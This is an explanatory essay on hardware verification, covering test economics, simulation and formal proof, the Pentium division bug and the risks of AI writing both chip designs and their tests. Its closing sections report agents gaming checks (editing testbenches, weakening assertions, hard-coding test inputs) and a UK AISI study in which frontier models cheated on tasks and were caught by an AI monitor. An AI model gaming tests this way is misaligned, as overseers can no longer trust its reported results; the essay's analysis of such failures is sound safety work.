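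**Small first batches.** Several design teams can share a set of masks and split the chips on each wafer. According to ALLPCB, a circuit board supplier, this often costs each team tens of thousands of dollars, but it takes as long as a full production run and yields only a few chips. A company can also sell a small batch before it builds millions. If Intel had found the Cougar Point error after 10,000 sales, repairs at $92 each would have cost less than $1 million. But a small batch is unlikely to reveal faults that take a long time to appear. If 5% of chips failed within three years, then even if failures came at a steady pace, a hundred chips in normal use for a month would produce about 0.14 failures on average, so probably none would fail.

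### The case for one more month of verification

How much checking is worth paying for depends on what an escape, an error that reaches the finished product, would cost. Another month of verification pays for itself if

*fall in the chance of an escape × cost of an escape > cost of the month's work + sales lost through the delay*

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. A month of verification costs $2 million in salaries and computing, and each month of delay costs $6 million in sales. An error that escapes verification would cost $200 million. The chance of one is now 10%, and another month of tests would catch three in ten such errors, lowering it to 7%. That month would save an expected $6 million (3% of $200 million) but cost $8 million, so on these numbers the company should tape out now.

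Now suppose AI cuts the design work from ten months to four, while an escape still costs $200 million.

| Illustrative case | Chance of an escape, before and after the month | Expected saving | Cost of the month | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% to 7% | $6 million | $8 million | −$2 million |
| With AI, sales start when the chip is ready | 10% to 7% | $6 million | $8 million | −$2 million |
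| With AI, sales start on a fixed date | 10% to 7% | $6 million | $2 million | +$4 million |
| With AI, sales start when ready, but more errors remain | 16% to 11.2% | $9.6 million | $8 million | +$1.6 million |

If a company can sell a chip as soon as it is ready, delaying it by a month for more testing costs as much in sales as it did before, even if the team has saved six months. The saved time therefore doesn't strengthen the case for the extra month. The case is much stronger if the launch date is fixed, as it may be for a chip that goes into next year's car, because a chip finished early would only wait on a shelf and the month costs nothing in sales. The case is also stronger if the AI's design has more errors left in it, because the same tests then catch more of them.

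Faster design may also lead a company to make more chips. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that nobody is hiring enough people to match. If the company in the example went from one chip a year to four, each with a 10% chance of an escape, its expected annual loss would rise from $20 million to $80 million. If the chips failed independently, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be 34%. If the same AI put the same mistake into all four, years with an escape would be rarer, but the company could face four recalls at once.

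The calculation assumes that the extra month goes into tests that could find the error. Another month of RTL simulation would not have caught the Cougar Point fault, which appeared under heat and high voltage. The calculation also works only for losses that money can compensate. When an escape could kill someone, a company cannot simply put a price on the death and tape out if the result favours it. The safety standards for cars and aircraft set the required rigour by how badly a failure could hurt people.

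## What chip verification can and cannot establish

Engineers can test a chip's logic by running it on some inputs and judging the results, but a passed test shows only that the design gave the right answer for those inputs. They can also prove a statement about the logic for every input, though the proof covers only that statement and applies only to the model of the circuit that the proof tool works on.

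### Simulation, coverage and emulation

In directed simulation, an engineer writes each test by hand, such as one that holds the motor cut-off's switch for 11,000 ticks. A pass shows that the design handles that sequence of inputs correctly from that starting state. The engineer has to judge how far the result applies to other sequences.

In constrained-random simulation, the testbench picks inputs at random within limits that the engineer sets, and those limits can determine whether the test finds an error. If the testbench decides on every tick, with even odds, whether the driver is holding the switch, the chance that the switch is held for 10,000 ticks in a row is less than 1 in 10^3010, so in practice the test will never expose the 13-bit counter. If the testbench instead picks the length of each press at random, from 1 to 20,000 ticks, then on average half the presses run past the ten-second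 limit, and the chance that ten presses all miss the error is about 1 in 1,000.

Line coverage counts the lines of code that ran. A three-second press followed by a release runs every line of the cut-off, so a 13-bit version can reach 100% line coverage and still contain the error. Branch coverage also records whether each condition came out both true and false, so it would show that `count < 10000` was never false. No test can make it false in the 13-bit design, so an engineer could waive the gap as unreachable and miss the bug that causes it.

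A testbench that never checks the outputs can reach full coverage. As Zheng and colleagues write, no single metric can establish that verification is complete. Coverage is more useful for finding what the tests have neglected. Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* describes a suite of more than 12,000 tests that exercised less than 10% of the paths through the chip's microcode. The simulated chip ran at about three cycles a second, so the test writers had avoided slow operations such as memory faults. When they added these operations to the tests, they found several bugs.

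By tape-out, Intel had simulated 238 billion cycles of the Pentium 4 on several thousand computers. A one-gigahertz chip runs that many cycles in about four minutes (Bentley's paper gives two). Emulators run much faster than simulation, so a pass covers many more cycles. It means the same as a pass in simulation, but the checks are often weaker, because a program can finish without crashing and still have calculated a wrong number.

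### Proofs about the motor cut-off

An assertion is a statement about a design's signals that must always hold. In SystemVerilog, an extended version of Verilog, the ten-second limit looks like this:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  switch_held [*10001] |-> !motor_on);
```

The first line makes the tool check the assertion on every tick. In the second, `switch_held [*10001]` matches 10,001 ticks in a row with the switch held. The arrow means that whenever the left side matches, the right side must be true on that same tick. So the motor must be off once the driver has held the switch for more than 10,000 ticks.

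A simulator can check this assertion while tests run. If no test holds the switch long enough, the left side never matches and the assertion passes without testing anything, which engineers call a vacuous pass.

Model checking is a form of formal verification in which a tool tries to prove an assertion for every possible sequence of inputs. Bounded model checking covers every sequence up to a fixed length. With a bound of 100 ticks, the tool covers all 2^100 patterns of pressing and releasing the switch, but the 13-bit cut-off still passes because its error takes 10,001 ticks to appear. A bound of 10,001 would expose the error, but longer bounds need more computing, and on a large circuit the tool may never reach that bound.

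Induction does away with the bound. The engineer chooses a statement about the circuit's state and proves that it is true at the start, and that if it is true on one tick it is also true on the next. For the cut-off, let *h* be the number of ticks for which the driver has held the switch, capped at 10,000. The statement is that count always equals *h*:

- at the start, both are zero;
- if the driver releases the switch, both return to zero;
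- if the driver holds it and count is below 10,000, both go up by one;
- if the driver holds it and count is 10,000, both stay there.

Count therefore equals *h* however long the circuit runs, and the motor is off whenever *h* is 10,000. With a 13-bit register, the third step fails. When count is 8,191 and the driver is still holding the switch, *h* rises to 8,192 but count wraps to zero. A tool can find this failure by examining a single tick, without simulating the 8,191 before it.

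Choosing the statement to prove by induction is the hard part. If it is too weak, the induction step can fail from a state the circuit never reaches, and an engineer has to work out whether the failure is real.

A pass in equivalence checking is only as useful as the description the design is compared with. The 13-bit cut-off passes against its own netlist but would fail against the correct 14-bit version or a golden reference program that counts to 10,000.

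### How much a run of passed tests shows

Most designs are too large to prove in full, so engineers need to know how much confidence they can take from tests alone. Suppose a design gives a wrong result with probability *p* on each randomly chosen test, and the tests are independent. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

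(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a design passes *n* tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is 0.3%, because a design with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

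For arithmetic circuits, even millions of tests give only a loose bound on the failure rate. *RTLScout* (2026) used AI agents to make circuits more efficient, including an adder for 32-bit floating-point numbers, and checked each version of the adder against a golden reference on 16 million pairs of inputs. If those pairs had been random, the bound would be about one failure in 5.3 million. A circuit that failed at exactly that rate would get about 3.5 trillion of the 2^64 possible pairs wrong. *RTLScout* chose its pairs deliberately, so this bound does not strictly apply, and well-chosen tests can do far better than random ones.

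### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, calculated quotients two bits at a time. At each step, it used the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder to look up the next digit of the quotient, from −2 to 2, in a table with 2,048 entries. If a digit was slightly too high, the next one could be negative to correct for it.

*Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which is based on a microscope examination of the chip, reports that sixteen entries were missing from the table, five of which mattered. Those five should have contained 2 but contained 0, an error too large for later steps to correct. Intel blamed a script that left out five entries, but the pattern seen under the microscope suggests a mathematical mistake about where the table's region of 2s should end.

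The divider reaches a bad entry only after a rare sequence of intermediate results. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* reports a failure rate of 1.14 × 10^-10 for random pairs of operands, or about one in nine billion. Six billion random divisions would have had an even chance of exposing the bug. A 95% chance would have required about 26 billion, by the rule of three (3/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate).

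At its fastest, a 100 MHz Pentium could do 220 billion divisions a day, one every 39 clock cycles or so. Koe, in *Pre-Silicon Validation of Pentium*, gives the speeds that Intel had available before manufacture: tens of cycles a second in software simulation, and 300,000 on an emulator. At 39 cycles per division, a single machine doing nothing else would have needed these times:

| Where the divisions run | Clock cycles a second | Time for 26 billion divisions |
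|---|---|---|
| Software simulation of the chip | 30 (assumed) | About 1,100 years |
| Emulator | 300,000 | About 40 days |
| Finished Pentium | 100 million | About 3 hours |

Intel could have shortened its simulation of the Pentium by simulating only the divider or by using many computers. Before manufacture, it ran an emulator of the chip for trillions of cycles. The emulator booted all the major operating systems and ran dozens of applications without revealing the chip's division bug, probably because such programs rarely divide and nobody checked each quotient. Intel's tests found the bug in mid-1994, after the chip had gone on sale. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found it independently that October while studying prime numbers.

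Better-chosen tests would have found the Pentium division bug sooner. Tim Coe, an engineer who reconstructed the divider from its wrong answers, estimated that divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 fail about once in 200,000 divisions. At that rate, 600,000 such tests have a 95% chance of exposing the bug, but before anyone knew about it, testers had little reason to pick those divisors. Because the error rate depends on the operands, a bound from random tests applies only to random operands. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt put the rate from one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand, depending on the application, according to Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*.

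Bryant (1996), in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, showed that a proof could have found the bad entries. The proof concerns a single step of the division, which produces a new remainder of 4(*P* − *qD*), where *D* is the divisor, *P* the current remainder and *q* the digit from the table. The method works as long as the remainder stays between −8*D*/3 and 8*D*/3. Bryant used a tool to check that every remainder in this range leads to another in the same range, the same kind of induction as for the motor cut-off.

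For example, if *P* is 2.6*D* and the table gives the correct digit 2, the new remainder is 2.4*D*, which is in range. If the table gives 0, the new remainder is 10.4*D*, far outside the range. The tool covered every allowed combination in about ten minutes on a workstation of the time, and the check failed when the five entries were 0. The proof covers every allowed remainder directly, whereas a random test reaches a bad entry only if an unlucky run of results leads to it.

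Bryant left out exponents and rounding, and proving a whole divider correct was not yet feasible. *Divider verification using symbolic computer algebra and DDCO* (2023) reports automatic correctness proofs for complete gate-level dividers up to 512 bits wide.

Intel used more than 10,000 proofs on the Pentium 4, and they found over 100 of the 7,855 logic bugs that the team recorded before tape-out. Bentley believes that about 20 of these would have escaped every other check before manufacture. One was a multiplication error that random operands would trigger about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts. A chip doing a billion random multiplications a second would take 16,000 years, on average, to hit it once. Kaivola reports in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel® Core™ i7 Processor Execution Engine* that Intel later replaced testing with proof for the part of its Core i7 that carries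 out instructions.

### AI-written circuits under proof

Arithmetic is also where proof has worked best on AI-written hardware. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a C program that defines the correct results. A compiler's analysis divides the program into its functions. For each function, an AI agent writes RTL and a harness, which is code that gives the C and the RTL the same inputs and requires the same outputs. An equivalence checker then either proves that the two match or finds an input for which they differ. A second agent uses this counterexample to correct the RTL and can try up to 20 times.

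The researchers tested the system on arithmetic for 16-bit floating-point numbers and for HiFloat8, an 8-bit format used in a recent Huawei AI chip. The largest design came to about 1,130 lines of RTL, less than a fifth of the smallest reference decoder in AIChipBench. They ran each of 23 modules 20 times:

- The first attempt passed the equivalence check in 5% to 95% of runs, depending on the module.
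- After corrections, 70% to 100% of runs passed.
- On one module, the final success rate was 95% with counterexamples and 55% without them.
- When the AI received the C program only as text and had to correct a whole 16-bit adder at once, it never succeeded.

The agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the success rates are probably out of date.

The proven circuits were larger and slower than those of human engineers. The HiFloat8 multiplier took up 37% more area than an engineer's version and had an 85% longer delay. The 16-bit multiplier took up 21% more area and had a 42% longer delay. An equivalence check doesn't measure speed or size, so a company would still have to optimize these circuits and then prove the optimized versions.

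The proofs depend on the C programs and the harnesses being correct. Li and colleagues wrote the HiFloat8 programs by hand, and if one of them contains a mistake, a circuit proven to match it would contain the same mistake. The agent that writes the RTL also writes the harness, and if the harness leaves out an output, an error in that output could go undetected. For clocked designs, the harness follows a calculation for the number of clock cycles it needs to produce a result, which would not by itself cover a reset partway through.

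Google had an easier starting point when its AlphaEvolve agent rewrote the Verilog for a matrix-multiplication circuit in a TPU, the company's own AI chip, because a trusted version of the circuit already existed. The agent removed bits that the circuit didn't need. Google DeepMind (2025) required the change to pass "robust verification methods" before it went into an upcoming chip, but did not name the methods. TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, and synthesis tools later independently found the same saving. An equivalence check suits this kind of change because the new circuit must give exactly the same results as the old one.

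AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool in TPU design. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit the tool proposed as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into the next generation of chips. An equivalence checker can check such a circuit even if engineers find it hard to follow. But Google has not said how it checked this one, so the circuit's use in a product is weaker evidence of correctness than a published proof would be.

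### Where proofs and tests stop

The cut-off's counter has 14 bits and 16,384 possible states, few enough for a computer to check one by one. Each extra bit doubles that number. Nineteen such counters have 2^266 combined states, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Janapa Reddi and Tschand's *The Trust Problem*. Proof tools avoid listing states individually, but on large designs they still run out of time or memory, a problem engineers call state explosion. The result is then inconclusive, and the team has to rely on bounded proofs and tests. Intel limited its Pentium 4 proofs to the floating-point units and the instruction decoder, where bugs had escaped detection in earlier chips.

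A proof can also succeed because the assertion is too weak. A circuit that never turns the motor on satisfies the ten-second assertion, so the cut-off needs a second assertion that the motor runs when it should. Such gaps are easy to miss. Janapa Reddi and Tschand give a sample assertion meant to ensure that a data queue never overflows, but it requires only that the queue's item count equal its maximum whenever something writes to a full queue. A queue that overwrites an old item without changing the count would pass.

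RTL describes a chip's logic in ones, zeros and clock cycles, and omits physical properties such as voltage, temperature and delay. Some early Intel 386 processors gave wrong results in 32-bit multiplication at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed, because the layout left too little electrical margin. These errors could have occurred even if the RTL had been proven correct. Timing analysis and other sign-off checks can catch some physical problems before manufacture, but some defects appear only on the physical device.

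The checker can have bugs too. Bryant's proof needed a checking circuit of about 4,300 gates for a division step of about 1,100. Bryant still thought the effort worthwhile because the checker could use a simpler, more conservative design and allowed a comparison between two very different circuits. At Intel, the code that tested each section of the Pentium 4 had a significant number of bugs.

If people test a design less because they trust a proof, a faulty proof can let a bug through. The Pentium bug is a disputed example. Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk the lookup table and relied on a faulty proof that the change was safe, so the testers did not examine it thoroughly. *Intel's $475 million error* gives good reasons to doubt this. Colwell says the table came from the earlier 486, but the 486 did not use one for division. The Pentium's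 table circuit also had unused rows that engineers could have removed if they were short of space.

### What changes when AI writes the design

These limits are the same whether an engineer or an AI wrote the design. A 13-bit counter passes and fails the same checks either way. But AI can produce many more candidate designs, which gives flawed ones more chances to pass imperfect checks.

Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct design and rejects 95% of defective ones. The figures in the table are illustrative, except for 5%, which was the first-attempt success rate on FormalRTL's hardest module.

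| Share of candidates that are correct | Correct designs accepted, out of 1,000 candidates | Defective designs accepted | Defective share of accepted designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 5% | 50 | about 48 | 49% |

If an agent keeps writing new versions until one passes a set of tests, only 5% of its versions are correct, and the tests also pass about 5% of the defective ones, then about half the designs it hands over will be defective. The same tests would be fairly safe with a more reliable author. A proof against a sound reference rejects all the defective versions, so a low success rate only adds computing time.

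Retries also weaken the rule of three, which assumes that the tests are a fresh random sample. If an agent has seen a test fail and changed the design until it passed, that pass is weak evidence about other inputs. A team using the rule should therefore count only tests that had no part in the agent's debugging, such as AIChipBench's hidden tests. Having an AI write both the design and the assertions doesn't solve this, since it may misread the specification the same way in both.

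Much less is known about whether AI makes different kinds of mistakes from people. In FormalRTL, the final success rate fell from 100% to 70% for the HiFloat8 adder and from 100% to 80% for the multiplier when the design had to spread its work over several clock cycles. Most of the faults found in AIChipBench's accepted designs also followed resets, late responses or leftover data. Both results suggest that AI has more trouble with time and stored values than with arithmetic. But human engineers find such designs harder too, and neither project measured people on the same tasks. Until someone makes that comparison, a team checking AI-written RTL has good reason to add tests and proofs for resets, delays and stored values while keeping the tests it already uses for human mistakes.

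## Independence when AI writes both the design and its tests

A test can expose a mistake only if the test's author did not make the same one. If an AI misreads a requirement and writes both the circuit and its tests from that misreading, the circuit passes. Engineers guard against this by making verification independent of design, in up to four ways:

- different people do the two jobs, so nobody judges their own work;
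- the tester works from different information, usually the requirement rather than the finished RTL;
- the tester uses different tools, so a bug in one simulator can't hide a bug in the design;
- the tester is prone to different mistakes.

Only a difference in mistakes actually catches errors. Different people, information and tools make that difference more likely but do not guarantee it.

An AI that writes both the design and its tests can use different information for each. In *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026), a language model plans the tests from the specification alone, so a coding mistake in the RTL, such as a register that is one bit short, can't carry over into the tests. The design and tests can still reflect the same misunderstanding of the specification, because the AI reads the same text for both.

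### One misreading in three files

Suppose the only requirement for the motor cut-off is "The motor shall switch off after 10 seconds." An AI could take this to mean ten seconds per press. The engineer who wrote it may have meant ten seconds of total running time across presses, resetting only after the motor has had time to cool.

| What the driver does | Motor runs, if the limit applies to each press | Motor runs, if the limit applies to the total |
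|---|---|---|
| Holds the switch for 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Holds it for 11 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Holds it for 9 seconds, lets go briefly, holds it for 9 more | 18 seconds | 10 seconds |

The AI writes RTL that clears the counter whenever the driver releases the switch. Its testbench holds the switch for eleven seconds, and the motor stops on time. Its assertion requires the motor to be off once the driver has held the switch for more than 10,000 ticks, and a proof tool confirms this for every possible sequence of inputs. The RTL, testbench and assertion are consistent, but a driver with a frozen window can still run the motor for 18 seconds or longer by releasing the switch and pressing it again.

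A tester who had read the requirement the other way would have tried two nine-second presses and seen a failure. Somebody would then have had to ask the author of the requirement, before tape-out, which reading was right.

Misreadings like this are common. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) separates errors caused by weak knowledge of RTL from those caused by misreading the specification. Larger models and specialized training reduced the first kind, but misreadings remained the main obstacle. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026) generated ten designs for each of five difficult tasks. The ten designs for each task showed between four and nine different behaviours.

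Some developers see a single source for design and tests as an advantage. In *Hey AI, Generate Me a Hardware Code!*, Gadde, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the chipmaker Infineon in which GPT-4o agents write both the RTL and the assertions from one specification. They argue that this eliminates any divergence between design intent and verification goals. But a divergence would reveal that the specification had been misread. The control logic of a timer, one of their five test designs, had bugs at every model setting they tried, and an engineer needed about 15 minutes to correct it.

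A mistake in only the design or only the testbench is easier to notice than one they share. In *VHDLSuite* (2026), one model wrote both, and the design kept failing because the testbench contained a wrong expected value. After the model corrected the value, the unchanged design passed all 132 checks. Such a mistake wastes time but is less dangerous than a shared one, as long as nobody changes the correct design to match the wrong value.

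### The case for a second model

A company could have one model write the design and another developer's model write the tests. The argument that this restores independence needs four premises:

1. The second model works from the requirement and does not see how the first model read it.
2. When the first model misreads a requirement, the second seldom misreads it in the same way.
3. When their readings differ, a test or assertion fails.
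4. Whoever handles the failure finds out which reading is right, instead of changing the test until it passes.

A company can ensure the first premise by controlling which files each model sees. The second is a matter of statistics. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

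Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and the probability that both models err is *p*₁*p*₂.

Suppose the designing model misreads 10% of requirements and the testing model misreads 5%. If their errors are independent, both misread 0.5% of requirements, so the tests catch 95% of the designing model's misreadings. In the worst case, the designing model misreads every requirement that the testing model does. Both then misread 5% of requirements, and the tests miss half of the designing model's misreadings. These figures assume that each requirement has only one wrong reading. If a requirement has several, both models can misread it and still disagree, so fewer errors would get through.

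### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The same question arose with programs written by people. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Some engineers also proposed testing programs in pairs and treating any output both agreed on as correct. A company that relied on tests from a second model would be doing much the same thing.

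*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of this idea. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted program.

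Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If failures were independent, one would expect about 126 such tests, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Several forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. Students 3,000 miles apart had found the same parts of the problem hard. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults, because they had corrected it after an earlier experiment.

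The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate and the programmers had followed no disciplined process. They also cited their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults differ. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs, developed much as the critics recommended, had also rejected the assumption that failures are independent.

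The reply is one side's account, but the NASA result strongly supports it because one of the critics took part in that study. The critics were right that the experiment did not show N-version programming to be useless, and Knight and Leveson never said it did. Voting among three of their programs lowered the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001.

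Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests can't establish independence at the reliability aircraft need. Critical aircraft systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that two versions fail together no more often than that would take three billion hours (about 340,000 years) of testing without a joint failure.

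### How often different models make the same mistake

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the original specification, 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

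Most of these programs made no errors, but 21 failed at least once. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they calculated the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger. Some others differed from the reference because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

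Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting therefore removed errors that only one program in a trio made, but not those that a majority shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Two thirds of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and the share was higher on extreme inputs. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement expected from independent programs, compared with 24% when all five came from a single model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so telling a second copy of the designing model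 to act as a verification engineer is unlikely to add much independence.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false statements. They read the models' judgements from their internal activity and found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, switching to models from different families would lower the share of requirements that both misread from 2.9% to 2.2%, still far above the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent. In the experiment, pairs from different families accepted 8.9% of false statements together, and pairs from the same family accepted 9.8%. A second way of reading the models' judgements slightly reversed that order. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

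Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more strongly correlated errors. Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, but they did not test the largest models. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

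None of these studies involved hardware, and the best evidence from hardware is more favourable to a second model. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI reviewers judged whether RTL was correct. Each of five commercial models accepted a faulty design at most four times in 228 evaluations on the main set. They rejected correct designs more often. One model was 98% confident that a calculation would lose its upper bits, although the language's rules prevent this. Engineers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. The benchmark measures how many bugs a reviewer misses, which differs from how often it shares the designer's misreading.

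A second model is therefore worth having, and one from another developer is probably better than another copy of the first. But a company can't multiply the two error rates and treat the result as the chance that an error goes undetected.

### From a sentence to an assertion

Different readings of a requirement can cause a failure only if someone turns the requirement into something a tool can check. *Saarthi for AGI* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) describes how Infineon's Saarthi system does this. Its agents write a verification plan, restate each item as a list of signals and conditions, and turn that into an assertion. Other agents criticize the assertion and correct its syntax. A formal tool then tries to prove it, and the agents study any counterexample. An engineer steps in if the agents get stuck.

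Small departures from a requirement can weaken an assertion. In one example, a "done" signal had to go low on the tick after a "start" signal, unless encoding had finished. An earlier version of Saarthi added the condition that "start" had not changed since the previous tick. That assertion skips the first tick of every start, so it would never check a start that lasts only one tick. With the restatement step, the agents left out the extra condition.

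Kumar and colleagues measured how many assertions the tool could prove and how much of the design they covered, before and after an engineer helped. These are three of the six designs, with GPT-5 as the model:

| Design | Assertions | Proven, before and after help | Coverage, before and after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive block | 58 | 84%, 93% | 81%, 86% |
| Memory scheduler | 35 | 49%, 57% | 50%, 62% |
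| Floating-point multiplier | 126 | 62%, 100% | 65%, 93% |

The memory scheduler's specification was only a few lines long, so the agents had little to work from. More rounds without an engineer did not reliably help. On the automotive block, five rounds increased the number of assertions from 59 to 233, but coverage fell from 81% to 73%.

Even a score of 100% proven shows only that the assertions agree with the RTL. ProofLoop, the system described in *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026), makes this problem worse because when the formal tool finds that the design violates an assertion, the agent revises the assertion and tries again. This is reasonable if the design is known to be correct. But with the 13-bit motor cut-off, the agent could revise a correct ten-second assertion until the faulty design satisfied it. ProofLoop raised the share of proven assertions from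 43% to 82%, but the score doesn't show whether a revised assertion is better or now permits a bug.

Layered Formal Guidance, a framework by Tan and colleagues, uses assertions earlier, before the RTL is written. A model writes assertions from the specification, then translates them back into plain sentences and adds those to the specification. For a circuit that divides numbers, this step adds the requirement that the remainder be smaller than the divisor, which the original specification left out. The model then writes the RTL, and a formal tool checks it against the assertions. When a check fails, the model decides whether to change the RTL, the specification or the assertion.

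The extra sentences reduced the number of different behaviours to between one and three on each of the five tasks that had produced four to nine. After one round of corrections, all ten designs for each task behaved identically and passed the benchmark's official tests. On nine harder tasks from a floating-point unit, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 12% to 43%.

These success rates are meaningful because the official tests and reference designs came from outside the framework. The same model wrote the assertions and the RTL, so ten identical designs could all have been wrong in the same way. The added sentences are also useful because a person can read them. For the motor cut-off, the model might add "Releasing the switch resets the timer", and an engineer who knew about frozen windows could object before any RTL existed.

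### Planting bugs to test the tests

Some AI-written assertions pass vacuously because nothing triggers them. Tan and colleagues found that 8% to 11% of the assertions their tools could run were never triggered. A formal tool can check for this by searching for an input sequence that triggers the assertion.

An assertion can also be triggered constantly and still be useless. For example, an AI might write the sensible-sounding assertion that the motor cut-off's count never exceeds 10,000. The 13-bit version passes because its count never exceeds 8,191.

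Mutation testing finds such gaps. An engineer or a tool makes slightly altered versions of a design, called mutants, and runs the checks on each one. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the checks reject. Here are four mutants of the correct cut-off, which applies the limit to each press. The two simulated tests start from a count of zero and check only whether the motor is off at the end.

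| Planted bug | Press for 3 seconds, then release | Hold for 11 seconds | Proof that count never exceeds 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register one bit too short | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Limit of 12,000 ticks | Missed | Found | Found |
| Motor runs if the switch is held *or* time remains | Found | Found | Missed |
| Release never clears the timer | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Together the checks score three out of four, and the missing case shows that the engineer should add a test with two presses. In *Prompt. Verify. Repeat. LLMs in the Hardware Verification Cycle*, Hassan, Nadeem and colleagues describe researchers who judged AI-written assertions this way, by planting mutations in hardware designs.

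Mutation scores show more about the quality of tests than line coverage does. The tests that Nogueira and colleagues built for their programming problems ran 96.7% of the lines in the reference programs but detected only 86.1% of the planted bugs. A mutation score below 100% does not always mean the tests are at fault, because some of the planted changes do not affect the program's behaviour.

But mutation testing starts from the design and treats every change to it as an error. If the AI has misread "after 10 seconds", a mutant that limits total running time would be the correct circuit, and rejecting it would raise the score of the AI's tests. A high score therefore shows that the tests detect changes to the design, but not that they check for the right behavior.

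### Agents that satisfy the test instead of the task

An agent that has to make a test pass can do so without solving the problem. It could edit the testbench, weaken an assertion, waive a gap in coverage, or write a circuit that gives correct answers only for the test's inputs. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, because all of these count as success if success is defined as a passing test.

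The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or takes a forbidden action. It used another AI to look for cheating in records of cybersecurity tests. All five leading models tested cheated without being told to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI regards its counts as minimum estimates because the monitoring AI may miss some cases.

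These results show that a company can't assume a capable agent will leave the tests alone. The tasks did not involve hardware, so the results do not predict how often an agent would tamper with a chip's tests.

A second model offers limited protection here. If the designing agent can edit the second model's tests, it does not matter who wrote them.

### What the designing model must not control

The model that writes the design should not be able to change the requirements. It can point out that "after 10 seconds" is ambiguous and propose better wording, but a person who knows what the device is for should choose the wording. That person might write: "The motor runs for at most ten seconds in total. The timer resets only after the motor has been off for two minutes." Every person or model that writes RTL or tests then works from this version, and any later change needs the same person's approval.

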